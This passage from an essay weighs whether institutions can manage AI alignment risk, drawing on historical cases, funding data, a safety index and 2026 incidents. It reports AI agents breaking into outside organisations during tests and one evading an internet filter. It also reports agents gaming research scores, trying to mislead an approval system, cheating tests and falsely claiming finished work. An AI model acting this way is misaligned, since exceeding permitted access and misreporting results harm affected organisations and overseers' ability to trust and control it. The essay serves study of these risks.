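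The review excludes books, blogs and papers outside peer-reviewed journals, where much of the serious argument about alignment has appeared. Its search ended in September 2024, before the incidents of 2026. Bareis and colleagues credit Vance and the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to bring existential risk to the centre of American policy. That claim is hard to reconcile with Vance's speech in Paris or Andreessen's public attacks on people who fear AI.

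### What each view should predict for 2027

If Barnett is right, attention should lead to stricter rules as AI improves. In 2027 one would expect the Commission to use its new powers against at least one leading developer, the FTC to obtain changes in how companies test or release agents, and Congress to make serious progress on a binding law. The companies would meet the accord's January deadlines, and when an auditor found a serious fault, the board would act on it even if that delayed a product. The United States and China would have a working incident channel and begin comparing their tests.

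People who think institutions are inadequate should expect a lot of activity but little change. The companies would hire auditors, but the public would learn almost nothing about what the auditors found. The federal task force, whose report is due around the beginning of February, would recommend relying on existing law. The FTC would settle for promises about marketing and privacy. Europe might postpone its high-risk rules again before December 2027. A dispute over chips could stop the talks with China, whose trade truce with the United States expires on 10 January.

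Critics such as Bareis and colleagues should expect ordinary harms to dominate the year. On their view, lawsuits over harm to children, discrimination and fraud would change companies' behaviour more than audits meant to prevent loss of control, and evidence for the extreme scenarios would remain thin.

Some events would do little to show which of these views is correct. All three camps could expect New York's law to take effect and companies to publish more documents. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* mentions the Republicans' losses in November's midterm elections, which could also lead to more hearings whichever view is correct. It would be more informative if a regulator or outside auditor stopped a leading company from releasing a model it wanted to sell. One such case would not prove that governments can manage superintelligence,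 but it would be the first clear sign that their attention can restrain a developer against its commercial interest. If more serious incidents occurred and no government even tried to block a release, Barnett's expectation that rules would tighten as AI became more capable would look much weaker.

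## Acting before harm and learning after it

Anticipatory competence is the ability to act on a danger before it does harm. It differs from reactive competence, which is the ability to learn and correct course afterward. The Bletchley declaration and the EU's AI Act came before any AI disaster, while the White House accord and the federal investigation of 2026 came after AI agents had broken into outside computers.

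A society may be able to act before harm but not learn after it, or the reverse. To prevent a disaster, people must forecast it, persuade whoever controls the money, and pay now for a benefit that nobody may ever notice. After a disaster, the damage provides the evidence and much of the political will, so a society mainly needs money, skilled people and the freedom to change course. A town that rebuilds quickly after every flood may never raise its levee. Another town may have a high levee but no boats or evacuation plan in case water comes over the top.

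### Why voters reward relief but not prevention

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, measured the incentives that American presidents face. They combined election results from more than 3,000 counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. The spending covered relief after a disaster, such as compensation for ruined crops, and preparedness work to limit future damage, such as flood defences. They compared each county with itself over time, so lasting differences between counties could not explain the results, and they also allowed for national swings.

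A county that received $10 of disaster relief per person instead of $1 in the three years before an election gave the president's party about 0.8 percentage points more of the vote, which works out at roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, even when a project began and ended within one presidential term. The government spent accordingly, putting about $3 billion a year into relief and $195 million into preparedness.

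Yet preparedness was the better investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on it prevented about $7 of damage in a four-year election cycle and $15 in the long run. Their standard error implies a range of about $1.60 to $13 for the four-year figure, so preparedness probably paid for itself even if the estimate is far too high. The figure is an average, however, and further projects might prevent less damage because governments tend to do the most urgent ones first.

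The myopia named in the title explains only part of this. Voters responded no more strongly to spending in the year before an election than to spending over three years. They also rewarded relief only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it funded shared benefits such as clearing debris. Since only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, the data cannot show whether voters undervalue prevention or prefer direct payments to shared benefits. If they prefer direct payments, a government might win votes through prevention by paying households to protect their own homes.

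A memorable disaster can make prevention popular for a while. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, 64% of California voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control, although experts had been warning about the state's levees before the storm. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named levees and flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, but that probably doesn't explain so large a fall. Reactive competence can therefore lead people to guard against a repeat of the last disaster, if the work is finished before they lose interest.

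### The case for resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that societies were often wrong to rely on anticipation, or preventing harm in advance. Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety* that anticipation works only if people know what the harm will be, how likely it is, and which remedy will work without making things worse. They think this knowledge is often impossible to get. Resilience relies instead on general resources such as wealth, knowledge and capable organisations, which people can use against dangers that nobody predicted. For example, banning a suspect drug is anticipation, while a research industry that can quickly develop new drugs provides resilience. Prevention can also weaken resilience if it makes a society poorer or slows the growth of knowledge.

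Wildavsky allowed for exceptions, agreeing in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) described a situation so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe. In that situation, people would have to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

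Wildavsky's argument can support opposite conclusions about AI. It favours letting developers learn from AI failures if those failures are recoverable, but AI falls under his exception if a loss of control would be permanent. AEI (2024), an American think tank that generally favours free markets, used his work to criticise California's SB 1047 for assuming that a government committee could choose the right safety measures. Even if AI falls under the exception, officials would still have to know which measures work, and they are likely to know less the more unfamiliar the danger is.

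### Sleepwalk bias

People may prevent more disasters than voters' indifference to prevention would suggest. Schubert (2016) argues in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* that forecasters overestimate how often people fail to prevent avoidable disasters. Marx predicted that the ruling classes would not act to avert a bloody revolution. Others predicted environmental collapse, exhausted resources, or chaos when computers reached the year 2000. Schubert says that catastrophe was possible in most of these cases, but that determined and ingenious people prevented it.

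Schubert suggests two causes of this bias. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interrupt it, and forecasters confuse predictions (what they would bet on) with warnings (what will happen if nobody acts). If people who worry about existential risk share this bias, they are probably too pessimistic, though he adds that they may have thought about the matter long enough to overcome it.

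Readers replied with examples of disasters in which people had time to act but didn't do enough. Diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War, and the *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, yet many lifeboat seats went unused. Schubert answered that his claim was about the average error in forecasts, and that sleepwalking does sometimes happen. Another reader pointed out that testing the claim would require a representative sample of past predictions, which is hard to assemble.

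Schubert later listed the conditions that make sleepwalking more likely: the danger arrives too fast, people cannot clearly see it coming, it seems less pressing than other concerns, conflict or free-riding prevents cooperation, or the problem proves technically harder than people thought. Slow, visible dangers with known remedies are therefore easier to avert. Success against them is weak evidence about how people will handle AI if AI develops quickly, experts dispute the danger, and rival states and companies gain by rushing. Schubert gave AGI as a possible example of a danger that people might not see clearly in time.

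Forecasts can also change what they describe. Suppose the true risk of a disaster is 60% minus half of whatever risk experts announce, because louder warnings produce more effort. Announcing 80% makes the risk 20%, and announcing 10% makes it 55%, but announcing 40% is accurate because it makes the risk 40%. A reader of the essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* pointed out that an accurate forecast always exists when the risk changes continuously with the forecast. But no single number is accurate if governments ignore forecasts below 50%, leaving the risk at 60%, and act on forecasts of 50% or more, reducing it to 10%.

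The essay recommends conditional forecasts, such as "60% if governments do nothing and 10% if they act", which make the forecaster's assumptions about institutions explicit. They also help explain disagreements about AI, since one person may be assuming strict regulation while another assumes none. But even a good conditional forecast is hard to check, because if governments act and nothing happens, nobody sees what would have happened if they hadn't acted.

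### Four attempts to act early

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, left this uncertainty. Programmers had long stored years as two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. The programmer Bob Bemer warned about this in print in 1971, but most organisations began repairs only in the second half of the 1990s. American businesses and public bodies spent about $100 billion, by the Commerce Department's estimate, and very little went wrong. In one serious failure, a computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Italy started late and spent much less, yet also had few problems, which suggests that some of the American spending was unnecessary. But Italian organisations could use repairs developed elsewhere and depended less on old software. Y2K shows that institutions can prevent harm when the date is certain, engineers know the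 remedy, and each organisation would suffer from its own neglect.

Protecting the ozone layer required both acting before harm and learning after it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had measured severe losses. International action was then slow until British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC production while scientists were still establishing the cause of the hole. Stronger evidence soon followed, and amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cuts into a complete phase-out. Few companies made CFCs, and the largest producer, DuPont, had come to support international limits and could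 sell substitutes. AI developers have no comparable substitute to sell if governments restrict their best models.

In 1974, before any known harm, Paul Berg and other molecular biologists asked scientists to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated risk. American research funders issued formal rules in 1976, then relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated. The danger may never have been serious, so Asilomar is better evidence that scientists can pause together than that their pause prevented a disaster. The pause was also easy to arrange because the field was small, depended mostly on public money, and had little commercial business to lose.

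The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard faced a harder version of the problem. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that Szilard realised in the early 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous energy. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He expected many people to think it too early to act until it was too late. Leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien. They also thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

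The discovery of uranium fission made the danger much more plausible in January 1939. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Fermi later agreed to delay a paper when others outvoted him. Prominent British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. But Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had already published evidence that fission releases neutrons, the particles that could sustain a chain reaction, and declined to hold back further results. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official account, attributes the refusal to a letter that an American journal had published before all the Americans joined the agreement. Weart, who drew on private papers and interviews, found that the French team refused because it believed in open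 science, needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power, thought a bomb was many years away, and doubted that everyone would obey a pact promoted by two refugees.

Secrecy worked a year later, after war had begun in Europe. In 1940 an American committee began to review sensitive papers, and Smyth reports that scientists cooperated fully and voluntarily. One finding they withheld was that carbon could help sustain a chain reaction in a reactor. German physicists abandoned graphite, a form of carbon, after a misleading measurement of their own.

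MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises Katja Grace's study of the whole episode. She concluded that Joliot's publication led several powers to start weapons programmes, and that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German one. The delay may have mattered little, because the German project fell far behind for other reasons. Szilard also helped warn President Roosevelt in 1939, but official action was slow. Smyth records a first payment of only $6,000 for materials, in February 1940, and the government did not decide to expand the work greatly until December 1941. Szilard's foresight therefore did not give the institutions around him anticipatory competence.

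We can't estimate how often prevention works from these famous cases, but they fit Schubert's list of conditions fairly well. Y2K had a known date, the ozone treaty involved few producers, and the biologists had little to lose. Szilard's first attempt failed because the danger was disputed and competitors expected one another to publish. AI is more like Szilard's problem than the others, and delay also costs AI companies revenue.

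### When reaction is enough

A society with poor foresight can still avoid the worst if it learns quickly from smaller failures. This requires four things:

chance that reaction is enough = chance of surviving the early failures × chance of noticing them × chance of understanding them correctly × chance of changing in time

Each step's chance of success assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If that chance is 80% at each of the four steps, the chance that all of them succeed is 41%. Success at different steps is also likely to have shared causes. For instance, a company that monitors its systems closely will notice more failures and have better records for explaining them.

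In the last step, institutions have to keep up with the technology. If people need one month to notice an incident, three to understand it and two years to pass a law, they respond after 28 months. A company that needs the same four months to notice and understand the incident, but only two to change its methods, would respond after six. Either delay may be acceptable while systems remain easy to stop, but both would be too long if systems became uncontrollable in less than six months.

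Understanding may be the hardest step, because the same event can look alarming or trivial. A reader of *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who called a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Nothing disastrous happens in a warning shot, so anyone who doubts the larger danger can treat it as a small bug that engineers have already fixed.

People can agree that an event is important and still draw the wrong lesson from it. The Soviet Union's first satellite, Sputnik, shocked Americans in 1957, although they already knew about Soviet advances in science. According to *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, the annual budget of the National Science Foundation had tripled by 1959. The United States responded quickly, but it was trying to win a race with the Soviet Union. An AI incident that shows how powerful the technology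 is could likewise persuade governments to invest more in it instead of holding it back.

### The pauses of 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 tested all four steps. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April, the Anadolu Agency reported. These failures were survivable because the damage was limited and the developers could still stop their agents.

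These incidents took longer to notice than they should have. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its technical report. A developer that learns of its agents' behaviour a week late, after the victim has announced the attack, cannot count on stopping a faster or better-hidden one. The public learned of Anthropic's earliest breach about three months after the tests involved had begun.

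The developers let outsiders help interpret the events. METR, which examined the OpenAI agents, reported on 26 August that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. This diagnosis is more specific than malice or accident, and it points to a problem in how agents pursue the goals their developers set. Badly configured tests can explain how Anthropic's models reached outside systems, but better configuration alone would not make an agent respect a limit it could evade. People also interpreted the same logs differently, and the FTC chairman's view was that the agents were following instructions.

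Both companies then changed what they were doing. The details come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and reports by Reuters and the Press Trust of India.

| Announced or reported | What stopped | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | for two weeks, training by reward for models it planned to deploy; also its largest planned run of this kind | the large run restarted on 28 August, and GPT-6 Astra began rolling out on 3 September |
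| Anthropic, 31 August | outside hacking tests, and riskier training tasks for several weeks | Claude Opus 5.5 launched on 22 September |
| OpenAI, by 25 September | other training, testing and use with tools of its most capable models | OpenAI would resume training only when confident of additional safeguards |
| OpenAI, 28 September | the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved the release |

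The companies made these real sacrifices without a court order or a new law. But OpenAI's August measures did not solve the problem. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to restrict its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and in its own report it attributed the wider pause to this event. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Either way, OpenAI resumed its largest run in August before it could reliably keep its agents within bounds, then responded more strongly when they crossed those bounds again.

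Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of learning than a short pause, because OpenAI gave up a planned product launch. The model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters. The decision also partly shows anticipatory competence, since OpenAI acted on test results before the public could use the model. This restraint did not extend to the whole industry. Google announced its own new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, two days after the report, though it restricted initial access.

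In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Since October much of the follow-up has come through government, including the federal order to report incidents and the White House accord's December deadline for hiring outside auditors. Over the summer, developers were slow to notice or disclose what their agents had done. Outside evaluators and auditors address these weaknesses, and they will help most if they can see training records promptly and tell the public when a company ignores their advice.

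### Soares's forecast after four years

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares challenged the belief that people will take the danger seriously as a disaster becomes easier to see coming. He argued that anyone who relies on this has to explain why sensible advisers would have much more influence in 2041 than in 2021. He considered the answer that people who worry about AI would by then hold more senior positions. He had some sympathy for this but doubted that good advisers make much difference.

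A reader suggested that a warning shot might lead the main AI companies to slow down or concentrate on safety without any change in policy, perhaps giving researchers a couple more years. Warnings did lead companies to pause voluntarily in 2026, but the August pause lasted only two weeks. Someone defending Soares in the same discussion said that Soares placed more hope in companies than in governments, because the best companies were closer to being able to handle the problem. The voluntary pauses are evidence against the general claim that warnings change nothing, but less clearly against Soares's view, which mainly concerned governments.

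Another critic listed circumstances that help governments respond well: the danger could affect decision-makers personally, the harm is sudden, the story is easy to tell, influential advisers support action, and practical options already exist. A break-in by AI agents is sudden and easy to describe, which may explain why officials moved faster in 2026 than Soares's argument would suggest. Fewer practical options were available. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an exploratory essay, argues that almost nobody is planning what to do after such an event. Companies and governments could agree beforehand which incidents would halt training, who would investigate, and what evidence would allow work to resume. Such a plan would take some foresight, but much less than predicting exactly how an advanced system will fail.

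Reacting faster would still not solve the first of the four steps. The agents of 2026 were weak enough for people to stop them, study their logs and try again. If more capable systems fail for the same reasons, developers can learn a great deal from these incidents. But if greater ability produces new kinds of failure, such as a system that behaves well until nobody can shut it down, years of successful corrections could make people overconfident about handling a failure they cannot correct.

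## How institutions affect progress on technical alignment

To correct a dangerous failure in an AI system, developers need a method that works. The way universities, companies and public bodies are run affects whether anyone looks for such a method, recognises it and applies it in time, although who paid for the research has no bearing on whether a training method makes a model honest. Institutions can delay a solution through their choice of whom to fund and which problems to study, or by mistaking false solutions for real ones, ignoring warnings or giving researchers too little time.

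### Money and people

Funding is inadequate when capable researchers with promising ideas cannot get salaries or computing power. Money was very scarce until recently. In 2024 Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest charitable funder, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

Britain's AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project, a grant programme, in summer 2025. By February 2026 the fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million, a fifth of it from OpenAI. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen. The number of applications shows that plenty of researchers want to do this work, though many of the rejected proposals may have been weak. Also in February 2026, CIFAR, which runs Canada's public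 research programme on AI safety, added four projects at $165,000 each, for a total of sixteen.

These sums are small compared with AI developers' budgets. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* puts Google DeepMind's 2024 spending at £1.3 billion, excluding most of its computing costs. The entire Alignment Project fund is about 2% of that.

Charitable funding for AI safety has grown faster than the number of researchers. *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Longview, which directs donations, moved more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. The running total on Longview's website then rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026, though probably not all of this was for technical research. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022, but its author says the count misses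 some organisations. If these trends continue, experienced researchers may become scarcer than grants.

### Which problems researchers choose

A well-funded field can neglect its most important problems if researchers prefer those that are easy to measure, publish or sell. *A genealogy of AI safety* documents 323 events in 18 research directions between 2005 and June 2026, and finds that money and research attention rarely coincide because one tends to lag the other by years. This pattern fits Yudkowsky's model, in which a project goes undone unless a researcher and a funder both want it, but it doesn't show that the neglected directions were the important ones.

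Public funders can support research that isn't needed for any product. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, the Alignment Project covers research on how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that never attempt them. The grants cover subjects as far from commercial software as complexity theory and cognitive science, according to OpenAI, which donated to the project and says its donation does not influence the selection.

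Nobody can easily check whether a funder has chosen well. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) list steering research among the tasks on which human judgement is systematically unreliable, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They work at the AI Security Institute, so the warning also applies to their employer's programme.

### Telling real solutions from false ones

The most dangerous failure occurs when reviewers approve a convincing but flawed method and a developer deploys an unsafe system believing it is safe. Suppose that 5% of proposed alignment methods would work on a very capable system, and that reviewers accept 90% of these and 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 proposals, they accept 45 good methods and 190 bad ones, so only 19% of the accepted methods work. Tripling the research budget would triple both numbers and leave that share unchanged. If reviewers accepted only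 5% of the bad methods, the share would rise to 49%.

Results in alignment research are unusually hard to interpret. Bowkis and colleagues contrast "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, with "fuzzy" ones that have no clear standard of success. Researchers cannot safely test a very capable system by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests and weaker models, and then have to judge what the results imply. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an "aether", and physicists abandoned the idea after later experiments and theoretical work. AI developers may not get the chance to correct a mistake if it comes to light only when a deployed system causes a catastrophe.

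Sound results can also mislead when they share a blind spot. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and runs five tests. A safe model always passes, while a dangerous one has a 20% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, a model that passes all five has only about a 0.03% chance of being dangerous. But if one dangerous model in five passes every test because the tests share a flaw, and the rest fail them all, the chance is about 17%. Bowkis and colleagues worry that AI-written research will make such errors more common, because copies of one model share training and tend to make the same mistakes.

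Researchers sometimes recognize when an approach is not working well. In 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind published negative results on sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand, and gave the approach lower priority. The team could discover the problem because it had practical tasks to test the tool on.

### Whether warnings reach those who decide

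A correct warning does not help if the people who receive it cannot stop a release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most detailed outside grading of how companies handle this problem. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, asked seven experts to grade nine developers on evidence available up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
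|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C− | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | F | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D− | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The recommendations identify where a warning could fail to lead to action. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which body, if any, could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Meta's written whistleblowing policy is reasonable, but the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

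The grades measure practices, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that they do not certify how safely any model behaves. Reviewers relied largely on public documents. Four companies did not answer the institute's survey, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports, so some low grades may partly reflect secrecy. The institute also wants to use the grades to put reputational pressure on companies, so it has little reason to grade generously.

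Companies that do well in one area of the index tend to do well in others. On its numerical scale, the correlation between risk assessment and governance is about 0.9. A common factor of competence could explain this, but so could a halo effect, because the same seven people graded both areas. Publishing more could also raise a company's grades in both, because it gives reviewers more to reward.

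Sometimes a developer has no warning to pass on because its own tests missed the problem. Anthropic, which has the best grade for governance, reported in September 2026 that its pre-release audits had not revealed how severely misaligned some of its models were. It discovered this while examining that summer's security incidents. It has since added a test in which a model faces a hacking exercise that it cannot solve within the permitted limits. The test should catch a repeat of the same behaviour, but Anthropic says finding the most worrying behaviour before release is still difficult.

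### Time to finish

Good research can also come too late. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, said in 2025 that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough" compared with AI development. Public programmes move slowly by the AI industry's standards. The Alignment Project awarded its first grants about half a year after its launch, and the new Canadian projects have funding for one year, with a possible second. Whether this is too slow depends on when dangerous systems arrive, which nobody knows.

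Developers could give alignment research more time by waiting, though the leading ones have weakened their promises to pause. Alternatively, the research could speed up. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic asked whether AI models could help alignment researchers as much as they already help developers build new models.

### What automated researchers achieved

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested in August whether AI agents could fix ten known failures. These included deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, inventing facts, leaking private information, and obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to retrain a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed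 a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score.

The score combined three to five public tests, and a method that failed to improve any one of them got zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and hid one further test from the agents. The leading method improved results on the hidden test for all ten failures. The methods chosen for further checks also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly kept working in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

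For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the humans closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

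The contest was uneven because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky results. Chen and colleagues therefore decline to treat it as a direct comparison. Two of the three also list Anthropic, which sells the model behind the agents, as an affiliation. The hidden test and the trials on larger models are stronger evidence than the contest, because they show that the methods did more than score well on familiar tests.

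The study suggests that many measurable failures persist because nobody has spent enough time on them. Existing institutions had already supplied what the agents needed, including public tests, open models and a large published literature. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from a run on flattery, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%. When the agents couldn't read one another's results, the figure fell from 23% to 17%. Each comparison used single runs, so the exact effects are uncertain, but sharing knowledge apparently helps automated researchers as well as human ones.

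A separate trial was closer to commercial practice. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a simulated audit of the ten failures, while the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The winning method used only about 2,400 examples. However, the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and the audit covered only the behaviour Sonnet was trying to improve.

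### Problems without a score

Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise. Their agents needed someone else to identify each failure and build a test for it. A failure that is new, rare or too minor to notice in weaker models has no test, so agents have no score to improve. Studying dangerous behaviour that appears only after days of independent work would also take much longer than the half-hour experiments in August. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to keep improving in such cases, but perhaps more slowly than AI's other abilities.

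Agents can also exploit a weak score. Monitors found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model hoping for a lucky result, but eight had tried to mislead the system that approved their plans. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. The monitors could catch it because they had explicit rules and could read the agents' code and reasoning.

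When a task has no score, training an agent to please human reviewers can teach it to make mistakes that they miss. Bowkis and colleagues think this could lead to false confidence even if the agents have no hidden aims. They cite signs of the problem in current models. Given impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time.

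One proposed answer is to move in small steps, using each trusted generation of AI to help researchers check a slightly stronger successor. Bowkis and colleagues reply that a mistaken safety assessment at any step could leave a misaligned system helping to assess the next one. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* adds that people can still understand what current models are doing by reading their output directly. Success today is therefore weak evidence that people could supervise systems whose work they can't follow. The August study is good evidence that present institutions can deal with measurable failures, but it provides almost no evidence about how they would handle failures that people cannot recognise.

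### Difficulty as the common factor

Soares attributes the correlation between his requirements mainly to humanity's incompetence. The main rival explanation is that the correlation could come from the difficulty of alignment. The arithmetic of the competent and incompetent worlds applies equally to two worlds with equally good institutions, one where alignment is easy and one where it is hard.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, concedes much of this point in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He writes that many of Soares's ruin scenarios depend on alignment being hard, which makes the routes to ruin less separate than they seem. If ordinary training reliably produced safe systems, a careful developer would not need a lead of several years, a leaked model would be much less likely to escape human control, and managers who could not tell good alignment research from bad would do less damage.

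Byrnes nevertheless agrees with Soares that alignment is hard. He thinks today's language models behave fairly well because they learn mostly by imitating human text. He expects future AGI to learn mainly from rewards, as animals do, and nobody knows how to write a reward that would make such a system care about people. He is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, partly because programmers will be able to choose an AI's basic drives directly. Evolution, Yudkowsky's usual comparison, could shape human behaviour only through the drives it gave people.

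Even if alignment were easy, governments would still have to deal with the risk that people could misuse obedient systems or use them to seize power. Byrnes acknowledges that a known solution would also need competent people to apply it. Institutions also partly determine how hard the problem is. Byrnes argues that training models to succeed at tasks by any available means makes them more capable but also more inclined to lie and cheat. If he is right, a company that relies on such training because capable models sell well makes its own alignment problem harder.

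### Telling difficulty from incompetence

Cappelen and colleagues call the track record of alignment techniques uninspiring. A poor record could mean that the problems are hard or that the people working on them are bad at their jobs. Some observations would distinguish between these explanations.

| Observation | Points to difficulty if | Points to institutions if |
|---|---|---|
| Several well-funded teams tackle the same failure | all of them get stuck | some succeed and others do not |
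| Money and staff increase | progress hardly speeds up | progress speeds up |
| Researchers publish a cheap, effective fix | it stops working on stronger models | developers leave it unused |
| A task requires no new science | companies do it well | companies neglect it |

At present, the clearest evidence that institutions are inadequate comes from their failure to do things that require no new science. The Future of Life Institute advised Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish a full safety framework. No unsolved technical problem prevents them from doing so, or Google DeepMind from stating who can stop a release. Either bad incentives or a lack of ability could explain these omissions, but the difficulty of alignment could not.

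The grades for existential safety, which covers preparation for the most extreme risks, are harder to interpret. Even Anthropic, with a B for governance, gets only a D+. The best grade has barely changed since December 2025, when no company scored above a D, according to The Independent. This suggests that good management is not enough, since the best-run companies should otherwise have done much better. They still did slightly better than the rest, so institutions may also have some effect.

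People who follow the field closely disagree about why existing models still misbehave. In an online exchange, one participant blamed the difficulty of alignment, because very able people had worked on it for years without solving it. A commenter called suspected spinozist replied that most known misbehaviour looked fixable with present techniques, since some models showed much less of it than others, and that companies had often failed to make fixing it a priority. Another participant objected that developers who released models they knew would cheat on programming tasks did so because they could not find a solution in time. The August study supports suspected spinozist's view for failures that researchers can measure, since persistent, inexpensive effort reduced all ten.

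When failures are hard to recognise, the best available test may be to create some deliberately. An outside body could train a hidden fault into several copies of a model and ask different companies and universities to find it, giving each the same time and computing power. If every team missed the fault, the problem would probably be the methods available to all of them. If some teams found it and others declared the model safe, the difference would probably be in how the teams work. Real cases could still be harder, because the organisers could only plant faults they had thought of, and the teams would know there was a fault to find.

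## Whether a competent minority can be enough

A competent minority is a small set of well-run, well-informed actors within a society that is otherwise not up to the task. How much it can achieve depends on whether the task requires only one actor to succeed or every actor to avoid failure. If only a few teams can tell a safe AI system from a dangerous one, everyone else could still copy their methods. But a team that holds back its own dangerous system doesn't stop others from releasing theirs.

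### Tasks for the best and tasks for the worst

The economist Jack Hirshleifer drew this distinction for public goods, which benefit people whether or not they helped to provide them. On a low island where each farmer builds the dike along his own land, the sea comes in at the lowest point, so everyone's safety depends on the worst builder. In other tasks only the best effort counts, and Operation Warp Speed came close to this because one successful vaccine was enough to begin vaccinating. For ordinary public goods, such as a charity's funds, everyone's efforts add up.

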